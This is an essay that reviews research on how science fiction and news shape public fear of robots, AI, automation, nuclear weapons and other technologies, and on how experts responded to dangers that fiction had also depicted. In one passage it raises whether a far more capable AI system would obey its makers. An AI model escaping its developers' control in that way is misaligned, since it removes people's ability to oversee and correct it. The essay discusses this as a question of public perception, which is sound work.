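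In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Mara and Appel compared how uncanny three groups of visitors found an android robot. According to a summary by OnFiction (2015), a blog about the psychology of fiction, the group that had read a science fiction story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than the other two groups did.

The story showed Telenoid helping two people talk to each other, which may be why the result was the opposite of what someone worried about robot films might expect. The experiment shows that a short, friendly story can make people more welcoming of an odd machine for at least a few minutes. A story in which Telenoid attacked someone might have had a different effect.

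Appel and colleagues assigned 56 students to watch either the full-length film *Robot and Frank*, about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief and his care robot, or a film of similar length about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what such robots could do for elderly people. The difference was about one point on a five-point scale, and it was just as large about two weeks later.

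Their willingness to use a robot averaged 0.16 points higher straight after the film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, but both differences could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the true effect straight after the film could plausibly be anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the film increased acceptance indirectly. It gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their own principles better, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Random assignment fully supports a causal claim only for the first step. A prior liking for robots may explain why some students both said that robots fitted their principles and wanted to use them. Appel and colleagues also suggested that understanding a new technology better could put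 some people off it, which would help to explain why overall willingness hardly changed. They acknowledged that a film in which dangerous technology results from human hubris might produce more negative results.

Two surveys point in the same direction as the Telenoid experiment, but neither randomly assigned participants. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes to robots, though the number seen accounted for only about 8% of the variation in attitudes. People who had seen *Wall-E*, *Moon* or *Bicentennial Man*, which all have sympathetic robots, had more positive attitudes. Having seen *The Terminator* was not significantly associated with attitudes. Riek and colleagues acknowledged the selection problem,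 and 132 of their respondents were at a London screening of *Blade Runner*. In *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) surveyed 379 older adults, whose average age was 66, and found that those who remembered more robots from the media were less anxious about them.

### Warnings in the news

The newest experiments on AI dangers mostly use news articles and campaign messages instead of fiction. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and the rest British. Except for a control group, who read no headlines, participants read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in the style of the New York Times. Some read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, some about immediate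 harms such as bias, and some about benefits.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These ratings measure perceived danger more directly than Bingaman and colleagues' score for support, so the two results alone don't show that news has a stronger effect than film pictures. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

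Hoes and Gilardi were mainly testing whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such fall. The distraction therefore seems small, if it exists, at least in people who have just read a few headlines. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open whether such warnings draw funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms.

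It is also easier to raise people's concern than to get them to act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that nearer harms, such as job losses and damage to relationships or mental health, raise concern more. They work for advocacy and communications organisations, which have a practical interest in finding effective messages.

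Films may also mislead people by giving machines humanlike minds, as Javorsky complained. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder version of this idea on 815 US residents. Some read articles about how AI systems "think and make the decisions they do", and others read versions describing the same systems as mechanisms. The humanlike wording had little or no immediate effect on views about losing control of AI, job losses or AI's overall impact on society.

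A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Their views shifted substantially, and they began to describe AI in more humanlike terms. So people can change their minds about AI in a single session, which makes the lack of an effect from humanlike wording more informative. But Hou and colleagues did not edit the Doomsday articles to match the others, so they cannot identify which part of the packet changed people's views. Reading a few humanlike phrases is also a much weaker experience than watching a two-hour film with a character like HAL.

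### Lifelong viewers and people who build AI

None of these researchers could assign people to grow up with or without science fiction. Bingaman and colleagues showed some people a picture of Skynet and others no picture, but many people in both groups had presumably known about *The Terminator* for years, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder.

The follow-up in the *Robot and Frank* experiment lasted about 16 days, whereas cultivation theory concerns years of viewing. Hou and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for language, where small effects could build up as people repeatedly meet the same descriptions. An experimenter could assign people a robot film every week for a year, but adult volunteers would still start with years of earlier viewing.

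The experiments are even less informative about technologists. The participants were members of the general public, people on paid survey websites, social science students and museum visitors. A sample of 1,000 Americans would contain very few AI researchers, and even a strong effect on those few would barely change the average.

Appel and colleagues consider science fiction's influence on inventors separately from its influence on consumers. Science fiction might give inventors useful information or, more probably, encourage them to choose a problem or a scientific career. They mention case studies of aviation pioneers and virtual reality researchers whom fiction inspired, but describe the evidence as mostly anecdotal. Testing this properly would require assigning stories to children at random and tracking which of them later built the machines in those stories.

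## How public fear of a technology rises and fades

Experimenters have followed people for a few weeks at most, but public fear of a technology can take decades to rise and fall. Americans came to fear computers, automation and nuclear weapons, and each fear later faded. Computers turned out to be less like minds than newspapers had suggested, but nuclear weapons remained as destructive as ever. That a fear has faded is therefore poor evidence that people were wrong to have it.

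### Two accounts of the cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, asked why Americans had suddenly begun to worry about pollution when the pollution itself had changed much more slowly. His answer was the issue-attention cycle, which he thought applied to most domestic problems. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post, reprints his description of its five stages:

1. Before discovery. A bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but most people pay little attention. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than they are later.
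2. Alarmed discovery. Dramatic events, such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, suddenly make people aware of the problem. They are alarmed, but also confident that society can solve it soon.
3. Realising the cost. People gradually learn that a solution would require a lot of money and real sacrifices, often because many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Drivers dislike smog but want to keep their cars.
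4. Decline. Some people become discouraged, some find the subject threatening and suppress the thought, and others get bored. By then another issue has usually reached the second stage.
5. After the alarm. The problem gets only occasional attention. However, organisations that people founded during the alarm usually survive, so the problem still gets more attention on average than it did before discovery.

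Downs did not expect every problem to follow this path. Those that do usually cause serious harm to only a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting or no longer are. Human extinction through AI would kill everyone and nuclear war would seriously harm a majority, so his theory fits both dangers less well than it fits poverty or bad public transport.

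Researchers have tested the theory many times, and Gupta (2015) reviews their studies. Critics object that Downs underestimated how long new institutions can keep attention on a problem. His own example suggests another difficulty, that a drop in attention may not mean a drop in fear. By the end of the 1970s, few Americans still named pollution when pollsters asked for the country's biggest problems, but according to Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, public support for environmental protection had lasted.

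The psychologist Amy Orben (2020) described a different cycle in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. She argued that society keeps repeating the same four-stage panic over new technologies. In 1941, for example, the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared them to alcoholics. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to radio plays.

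In the first stage, panic creation, people see a new technology as a force that changes society by itself and nobody can steer. In one study Orben cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is a force that cannot be stopped. As children spend more time with the technology, adults connect it with whatever already worries them, such as teenage violence. In the second stage, which Orben calls political outsourcing, politicians win publicity by opposing the technology but leave scientists to find the solution.

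Scientists then study the new technology from scratch. They asked whether radio, comic books, television, video games and social media were addictive, each time without a theory carried over from the last technology. They usually begin by assuming that the technology affects all children in the same way, and only later ask which children and which content matter. In the final stage, their results come too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology becomes popular, and the cycle restarts. Orben found that in each of these cases, the public moved on to a new worry without evidence having settled the old one.

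Both accounts predict that fear will fade whether or not the danger does. Downs expects people to tire of a problem or balk at the cost of solving it, while Orben expects their worry to shift to a newer technology. Orben was writing mainly about children's leisure, and did not claim that every worry about technology is foolish. She and a colleague, Matias, later warned that science could not keep up with digital technology, and urged reform before the "age of AI" exposed society to further risks, according to the University of Cambridge.

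### Giant brains

Philosophers were asking whether a machine could think in the seventeenth century (Grabiner, *Computers and the Nature of Man*, 1986). The question became a popular news story in 1946, when the US Army unveiled ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Newspapers called such machines "giant brains". In *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin studied the early press coverage and later opinion surveys. She argued that this exaggerated image had slowed people's acceptance of computers at work and led them to expect easy solutions to difficult problems.

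The phrase in her title goes back to a 1963 survey by Robert Lee, who found two largely separate beliefs about computers among Americans, that they were useful tools and that they were awesome machines that could think. Someone could easily hold both, much as science fiction viewers in 2022 supported AI art while expecting it to hurt artists.

The awe weakened as computers became ordinary. Less than a decade after the first microprocessors appeared, Technology Review's *To Teach a Machine* reported that "thinking machines" had lost their mystery because even blenders and stereos contained software. It also described programming as a growing crisis, since somebody had to write all that software. Anyone who dealt with that software had the same reason as the younger Joy to doubt that computers were about to take over.

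In *Computer as Rorschach*, Turkle (1980) recorded how computing terms were entering everyday speech. Students talked of "dumping core" when an exam required them to repeat everything they had learned, and engineers with a hard problem complained of being "stuck in a loop". A brochure for a Hawaiian resort promised guests an addition to their "memory bank". Journalists had described computers as brains in the 1940s, and a generation later people were using computing terms to describe their own thinking. Familiarity had made the comparison less frightening, although it had not settled whether machines could think.

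History alone cannot show that using computers reduced the fear, because press coverage also changed and manufacturers such as IBM had tried to calm the public. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) offers more direct support. It found that people with personal experience of a new technology or social change were less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. But that belief is much milder than the fear that machines will outthink humanity. The people who stopped fearing giant brains had also become used to blenders and office computers, neither of which were more intelligent than their owners.

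### Automation and jobs

The fear that machines will take people's work is much older than the computer. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) traces it to the Industrial Revolution. The economist David Ricardo once thought machinery was good for everyone, but in 1821 he admitted that it was often very harmful to workers. The mass unemployment people feared did not follow, because machines could replace only a limited range of human tasks, factories needed mechanics and supervisors, and new industries appeared. By the late nineteenth century, economists outside the Marxist tradition had largely stopped discussing the "machinery question".

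This fear faded mostly because the predicted disaster for workers as a whole did not happen. Smiley (2022), investigating why people are sceptical of new technology, writes that such fears rarely come true. But handloom weavers who expected to be ruined were often right. Factories destroyed their trade within about a generation, and by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the gains from the Industrial Revolution.

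Mokyr and colleagues also observe that anxiety about technology has often returned when economic growth was weak. During the Great Depression, the labour economist Ewan Clague expected machines to keep displacing workers faster than other jobs could absorb them, but Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, wrote in 1939 that machines had little to do with the unemployment. In *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (2000), the historian Amy Sue Bix follows this debate in the United States from 1929 to 1981. The debate largely subsided during the Second World War, when factories were short of workers, and returned with the automation of the 1950s.

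By the early 1960s the alarm had reached the White House. In his 1961 speech proposing to send a man to the moon, President Kennedy also asked for a programme to retrain several hundred thousand workers whose skills automation and industrial change had made obsolete. The economist Robert Heilbroner warned that machines, already used on farms and in factories, were taking over office tasks such as sorting, filing, checking and calculating. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes his conclusion that human labour was gradually becoming redundant. Joy later found the same fear of obsolescence in Moravec's book, though Heilbroner did not expect robots to price humans out of existence.

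In August 1964 President Johnson signed a law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Unemployment had already fallen to about 5% (Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2014), so the worry outlasted the worst of the job losses. Governments are often late in this way. Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that their organisational activity on an issue peaks at the same time as public concern or just after it. The commission is an example of Orben's political outsourcing, since Johnson asked a panel to study a worry that politicians could not easily resolve.

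The commission reported in 1966 that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general, and that weak demand was the main reason for recent unemployment. By then the unemployment rate was below 4% and Americans were preoccupied with Vietnam and civil rights. The report probably calmed people less than the labour market did, because it is hard to believe that machines are ending human work when employers are short of staff. Americans lost interest when the expected disaster did not happen, rather than because they decided that stopping automation would require too much sacrifice, so Downs's third stage hardly features in this history.

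Fiction does not explain the timing either. Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which machines have left most people without meaningful work, appeared in 1952, when American unemployment was only about 3% and almost a decade before the alarm peaked.

### Nuclear weapons

The labour market eventually gave people a good reason to worry less about automation, but nothing comparable happened with nuclear weapons. The historian Paul Boyer, who wrote about the early years in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), described waves of concern and apathy. Americans were badly frightened after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, but the fear had weakened by the end of the decade. It rose again in the 1950s, when hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive fallout, fell sharply after 1963, and returned around 1980.

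Public fear of nuclear weapons declined after 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere. Tests continued underground, where most people could ignore them, and parents no longer had to worry as much about new fallout in their children's milk. But the American stockpile kept growing until about 1967. Boyer thought that the treaty had given people an illusion of safety, and that Vietnam had become the main concern of many activists. Many Americans also believed that the weapons deterred a Soviet attack, so giving them up seemed risky. This perceived risk is the closest any of the three histories comes to Downs's third stage.

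In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian Spencer Weart argued that some of the anxiety moved from bombs to nuclear power stations. Downs had allowed for this when he wrote that parts of an old problem may become attached to a new one. Weart also found that people had imagined atomic doom decades before anyone could build a bomb. However, widespread fear began only after a bomb had destroyed a city.

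By the early 1980s relations between the superpowers had deteriorated, and in June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people marched against nuclear weapons in New York. Americans' expectation of nuclear war also peaked that year, according to Powell (2023) in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*. The most vivid warnings came afterwards. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could block out the sun and bring temperatures down to −25°C. His team had hired a public relations firm to spread the news. The television film *The Day After* aired three weeks later. Powell found that these warnings did not reverse the decline in expectations of war that had begun after 1982.

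Powell argues that more immediate concerns, such as unemployment, affected how people responded. He also uses a distinction that Diamond and Bachman drew from surveys of American high school seniors between 1975 and 1984. They used "nuclear concern" for frequent worry about nuclear war, and "nuclear despair" for the belief that annihilation was likely and humanity would probably not survive. The two were uncorrelated. Concerned students were more interested in politics and more inclined to take part, while despairing students were less so. A public that has stopped protesting may therefore have lost hope rather than calmed down.

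### Two disaster films

*The Day After* showed a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and its aftermath. When ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, 46% of American homes tuned in, according to Nielsen figures reported by KTVZ. Estimates of the audience range from 80 million to 100 million. Several research teams had prepared to use the broadcast to test whether a frightening story alarms the public.

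*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes random national telephone surveys from the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. It also examines messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views of weapons or nuclear war, and no new movement followed. The one surprising change was a gain for President Reagan, whose military build-up many people had expected the film to discredit. Crossen and colleagues compare this to the public rallying behind a president in a crisis. The discussion programme that ABC broadcast straight after the film may have helped him, because his secretary of state defended the government's policy on it.

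Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reached a different conclusion because they asked about feelings and beliefs as well as policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

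Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity and controversy around it contributed to its impact. That is plausible, but current events may have contributed too. In the same week, the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on limiting such weapons. Crossen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by surveying people on a single evening, but they could measure only an immediate reaction. Neither study can show whether the film still affected anyone a year later.

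The National Education Association, a teachers' organisation, issued its first parent advisory, urging parents not to let children watch the film alone. The night after the broadcast, researchers telephoned a random sample of parents with children aged 3 to 18. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) reports that the film had not upset the children very much overall, but had upset older children more than younger ones. The researchers had predicted this age difference, reasoning that older children respond more to ideas and younger children more to what they see. If they were right, some of the fear came from understanding what a nuclear war would mean, which small children did not learn from the pictures alone.

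Twenty years later, the film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) showed climate change shutting down an ocean current and abruptly starting a new ice age. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) surveyed British filmgoers in *Does tomorrow ever come?* Those who had seen the film were significantly more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, and many said they felt strongly motivated to act. But they also thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely than they had thought before, and they had difficulty separating the science from the fiction. *Does tomorrow ever come?* claims only a short-term effect on attitudes.

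This is unusually good evidence for Joy's second explanation, that people discount a danger because it belongs to science fiction. According to the availability heuristic, a vivid film should make a disaster seem more likely, but these viewers thought it less likely. They were also more worried, so a survey of worry alone would have missed the discounting. A film about a robot uprising could presumably have the same two effects, making its audience more worried about AI but less inclined to believe that an AI catastrophe could happen.

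Anthony Leiserowitz studied the same film in the United States. In his research proposal, listed on the grants database Grantome, he predicted that the film would make people think of climate change as abrupt and catastrophic instead of slow and steady. He surveyed national samples before and after its release and found that viewers were more worried about climate change than non-viewers, but that public opinion as a whole did not shift. Some of the difference may be due to selection, because people who already worry about the climate have more reason to see the film.

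The lack of a national shift is easy to understand. Suppose that one adult in ten sees a film, and that it raises the share of those viewers who are worried by 10 percentage points. The national figure then rises by

0.1 × 10 = 1 percentage point,

which an ordinary poll of 1,000 people cannot detect. Those numbers are invented, but most cinema films reach a small part of the public. *The Day After* reached nearly half of all homes in one night and still left policy opinions much as they were.

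### Fear of AI without a disaster

The waves of nuclear fear followed explosions, fallout and confrontations between governments. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, Neri and Cozman (2020) found that fear of AI began differently. They studied Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk, and what kind of risk they meant. They used the theory of the social amplification of risk, which describes how people and institutions strengthen or weaken the public's sense of a hazard as they pass on information about it.

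People mostly associated AI with risks to humanity's existence, and this image became popular only after the last quarter of 2014. Neri and Cozman attributed the change to experts taking public positions, not to any actual disaster. In December 2014, for example, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Hawking was a physicist, so "expert" here includes people who don't build AI.

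Films don't explain the timing well, since *The Terminator* was thirty years old by then. Twitter users don't represent the general public, but the New York Times passages that Fast and Horvitz quoted suggest the same cause.

Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) found that, despite the warnings, both experts and other people who posted about AI on Twitter were mostly optimistic, though the experts were more negative. Some of the alarm about AI came from experts, whereas with radio and television, alarmed parents and politicians had turned to scientists for reassurance.

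### What keeps a fear alive

Repeated events did the most to revive the fear of nuclear war. Surveys of attitudes toward nuclear war became most frequent after the first Soviet atomic test, the invention of the hydrogen bomb and the Cuban missile crisis. Personal exposure also mattered. Fallout reached people's kitchens, and workers saw automation firsthand when their factories bought new machines. Most people in 2018 had no comparable experience of AI escaping human control, so they depended on what others told them about it.

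Organisations can keep a danger on the agenda between events. Environmental agencies and campaigns probably helped support for environmental protection survive the decline in attention that Downs predicted, although people could also still see and smell pollution. AI risk now has its own institutes and campaigners. If Downs is right about such organisations, they should keep average attention to AI risk above its 2000 level, even if the present alarm fades.

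Fear declined for more varied reasons than either Downs or Orben suggests. Familiarity reduced the awe of computers, more jobs reduced the fear of automation, and a treaty and a war drew attention away from nuclear weapons. Cost is the weakest of the proposed explanations here, because only the nuclear case fits it at all well. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade as people adapt, as earlier worries about portable cameras did. This seems reasonable for worries that people can check through use, such as whether a device is too intrusive. But someone who has used a chatbot for years without trouble has learned very little about whether a far more capable system would obey its makers.

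### Were people simply used to it?

In these histories, people were usually alarmed by a new technology and got used to it later, which conflicts with Joy's first explanation, that people treat each new breakthrough as familiar. Socrates complained that writing would make learners forgetful, and few people worry about that now. Radio, computers and automation also caused the most alarm when they were new. People got used to each technology by living with it for years, rather than by hearing about scientific progress in general.

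Habituation still explains part of what Joy noticed in 2000. Americans had been through the alarm about giant brains and now had computers on their desks. They had reached Downs's last stage for computers in general, but for intelligent robots they were probably still in the first, when a few experts worry and almost nobody else does. Public unconcern is normal at that stage, so Joy did not need a special theory about breakthroughs to explain it. The nuclear history also suggests that habituation is reversible, since after more than fifteen years of paying little attention, the public became frightened again within a few years.

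Joy's third explanation, Hillis's reassurance about gradual change, has some historical support. The economist James Steuart argued in 1767 that machines would normally cause unemployment only if they arrived very suddenly. A handloom weaver could seldom start again, but his children could become engineers or telegraph operators. Slow change gives people time to adjust, so they may have less to fear.

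People are also less likely to notice slow change. The American nuclear stockpile kept growing for several years after 1963 while public concern about it fell. Hillis may well have been right that people would get used to merging with machines, but getting used to it would not make it safe. Orben quotes Collingridge's 1980 warning that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become apparent, society has adjusted to it so thoroughly that control is difficult, expensive and slow. This is very close to Kaczynski's scenario of gradual dependence. If AI follows that course, the public may become alarmed only when it is too late to do much about it.

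## When experts acted on dangers that fiction had also shown

The public may get used to a danger that grows slowly, so it matters a lot whether specialists act before the danger becomes obvious. Engineered bacteria, computer break-ins, asteroid impacts, self-copying nanomachines and killer robots all appeared in popular fiction before specialists had decided what to do about them. The specialists mostly acted when people in their own field could explain how the harm would happen and when acting required little sacrifice. Stories influenced politicians and journalists more than they influenced specialists, and sometimes made the specialists' warnings harder to believe.

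### Engineered bacteria and *The Andromeda Strain*

In Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain* (1969), a deadly organism arrives from space. Scientists study it in a secret underground laboratory, where it eats through the seals meant to contain it. A film followed in 1971.

At about that time, biologists were learning to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other researchers feared that the altered bacteria would escape, infect laboratory workers and give them cancer. In 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists to postpone two classes of experiment until they knew how to do them safely. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the moratorium as voluntary and widely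 accepted.

In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly American scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They were excited by the new technique but terrified that they might accidentally create diseases, according to Cobb (2025) in *Money and murder*. They agreed on safety rules for laboratories, which led to guidelines in 1976 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

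Although the researchers had seen no accidents with recombinant DNA, they acted on an argument about a known virus, a known bacterium and a plausible route into the human body.

The historian Luis Campos looked for the novel's influence on these events and found references to the book throughout the scientists' letters and meeting minutes. In Science History Institute's *‘The Andromeda Strain’* (2025), an interview about his research, he explained that scientists had used the story before Asilomar to imagine what might go wrong. In 1974 the journal BioScience printed an editorial headlined "Andromeda Strain" that warned of "appalling dangers to the human race". Some researchers also thought they could learn how to build safe laboratories from the quarantine for astronauts returning from the moon.

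After Asilomar, the same scientists began to complain about the comparison with fiction. Berg was annoyed that reporters wrote as if he wanted to stop the research, when he wanted it to go ahead safely. Norton Zinder, another organiser, accused sensationalist newspapers of inventing monsters. At an NIH meeting, someone dismissed talk of the Andromeda strain as "molecular politics, not molecular biology".

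Campos's evidence shows that the novel gave scientists a shared vocabulary and a scenario to argue about, but not that they would have kept quiet without it. The gut bacteria Berg worried about had little in common with the novel's germ from space, and he said he couldn't think of a way to create anything like that germ. He was not responding to a frightened public either. The activist group Science for the People wrote an open letter to the conference because the public was not yet interested in the subject.

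*The Andromeda Strain* had a clearer influence on what happened next. The government's health secretary told people that the story was the reason they were discussing regulation. In a 1976 memo, Stanford's technology licensing office worried that the university would share the blame if a researcher released an "Andromeda strain". To protect themselves from criticism, universities built laboratories so elaborate that the practice became known as "Andromeda Strain Design Syndrome". Campos suggests that the story had led them to spend money on an imaginary problem.

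The scientists also had a selfish reason to act. According to Michigan Public (2025), lawyers at Asilomar warned them that less well-informed people would step in if the scientists did not take the lead. By writing the rules themselves, the scientists gave up some experiments for a while but kept most of the control over their field. The NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years, as experiments continued without causing an epidemic.

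### Computer break-ins and *WarGames*

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager uses his home computer to dial into an American military computer. He starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer nearly sets off a real nuclear war.

President Reagan watched the film at Camp David the weekend it came out. According to *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, Reagan kept thinking about it. On 8 June he interrupted a White House meeting to describe the plot to cabinet members and congressmen, some of whom suppressed smirks. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on computer security.

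New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* also credits the film. But both take Reagan's question from Kaplan, so they do not independently confirm his account.

Government documents support part of the story. Reagan signed NSDD-145 on 17 September 1984, but the directive does not mention the film, though a presidential directive would be unlikely to. It is mainly about foreign governments intercepting communications or gaining access to computers, and it replaced a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The Defense Department had opened a computer security centre in 1981, two years before the film. In 1970, a committee under Willis Ware, a computer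 scientist at the RAND Corporation, had already warned the department about the risks of shared computers.

Vessey could answer within a week because specialists had been studying the problem for years. The president may have learned about the danger from the film, but its writers had asked one of those specialists, Ware, whether their plot was realistic, and some of what the film showed came from his advice.

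Real break-ins also happened between Reagan's question and the directive. In the summer of 1983, investigators identified a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The film's influence is documented more directly in Congress than in the White House. In a 1984 report on computer crime, a House committee cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into others.

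Slaughter concluded in *The Wrath of Khong* that older science fiction had helped policymakers define a situation and consider what to do, but not work out the stakes or the chances of success. Reagan's question fits this well, since the film made him wonder about a danger, but he needed the general to tell him how serious it was.

*WarGames* also shows a second danger, a computer that controls nuclear missiles and cannot tell a game from a war. The directive dealt with intruders and eavesdroppers, which officials already knew were a problem, but not with machines that might start a war by themselves.

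### Asteroids and the giggle factor

Astronomers who warned about asteroids had trouble being taken seriously. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's near-Earth object programme, called this "the giggle factor". The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes him recalling that people would laugh and ask when an asteroid had last done any damage.

Scientists warned about asteroid impacts before the best-known stories about them appeared. The first asteroid known to cross the Earth's orbit was discovered in 1932, and the astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about the danger of a collision in 1941. In the late 1960s, engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to stop an asteroid heading for Earth, but no one acted on their plan. The subject became popular in fiction in the 1970s. Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973) opens with an impact that destroys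 northern Italy, after which humanity sets up a search system called Spaceguard. A comet hits the Earth in *Lucifer's Hammer*, by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, and the film *Meteor* came out in 1979.

The planetary scientist Clark Chapman took part in NASA's first workshop on the danger, in July 1981. In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), he wrote that these earlier studies and stories "perhaps (or perhaps not)" led to the sudden interest around 1980. He gave more weight to space exploration. Probes had photographed craters on Mars and Mercury, and the ages of moon rocks helped scientists estimate how often large objects hit the Earth. The geologist Eugene Shoemaker and others had shown that several craters on Earth came from impacts.

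In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and their colleagues concluded that the dinosaurs died because an asteroid six miles wide had hit the Earth. They had found a layer of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, in rock about 65 million years old. Chapman found no evidence that their work had prompted the NASA discussions that led to the workshop, so at least two groups seem to have taken up the subject of asteroid impacts independently.

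The danger was unusual because it was both enormous and unlikely. Chapman estimated that an object more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 100,000 years, which gives a chance per century of

100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Averaged over a very long time, impacts were expected to kill hundreds of people a year, similar to some familiar natural hazards. But people living between impacts would see no deaths, which made the danger easy to laugh at.

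Officials responded slowly. NASA held another workshop at the request of the House of Representatives. The workshop's 1992 report proposed the Spaceguard Survey, named after Clarke's fictional system, which would use six ground-based 2.5-metre telescopes to find asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Sagan and Ostro recommended more research partly because it cost so little compared with much else that civilisation does.

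In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. In *Mind your head*, Clarke (2000) wrote that this reminded people that the Earth could be hit just as easily. Congress considered requiring NASA to catalogue the large objects within ten years. In an article on the Israeli science website Hayadan, Clarke credited the comet with prompting the proposal but traced its content to the 1992 workshop.

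In November 2000 the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported that American astronomers were still struggling with the giggling, and that NASA was years behind schedule, largely because it spent only $2 million a year on the search. Chapman thought two 1998 blockbusters, *Armageddon*, about an asteroid, and *Deep Impact*, about a comet, were starting to force people to take the threat more seriously. NASA eventually found most of the largest objects, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to change the asteroid's orbit.

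Clarke gave the survey its name but did not claim to have discovered the danger. In Times Higher Education's *The risk of raining stones*, he called it "quite an old idea" and could not remember what had drawn his attention to it.

Felicity Mellor, who studies how scientists communicate, argued in *Colliding Worlds* (2007) that fiction had a larger and less welcome influence. She examined how a small group of astronomers promoted the threat of an asteroid impact. They told it as a story in which technology saves the world, and in her view such a story had to end with military action. Despite the controversy over weapons in space, the astronomers met repeatedly with scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme, to discuss ways of stopping an asteroid.

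Mellor's criticism concerns the solutions the astronomers considered, so it could be right even if fiction played no part in convincing them of the danger. But the astronomers had other reasons to talk to weapons scientists, since moving an asteroid at short notice takes a huge amount of energy and nuclear explosives supply more of it per kilogram than anything else people can launch. The weapons scientists also needed new work after the Cold War. It is hard to tell how much the story added to these motives.

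### Grey goo and *Prey*

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described microscopic machines that could copy themselves. If they escaped and kept multiplying, they might consume every living thing and leave only "grey goo". Joy made this kind of self-replication central to his essay. Two years later, Crichton published *Prey* (2002), a thriller in which a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a laboratory, evolves and hunts people.

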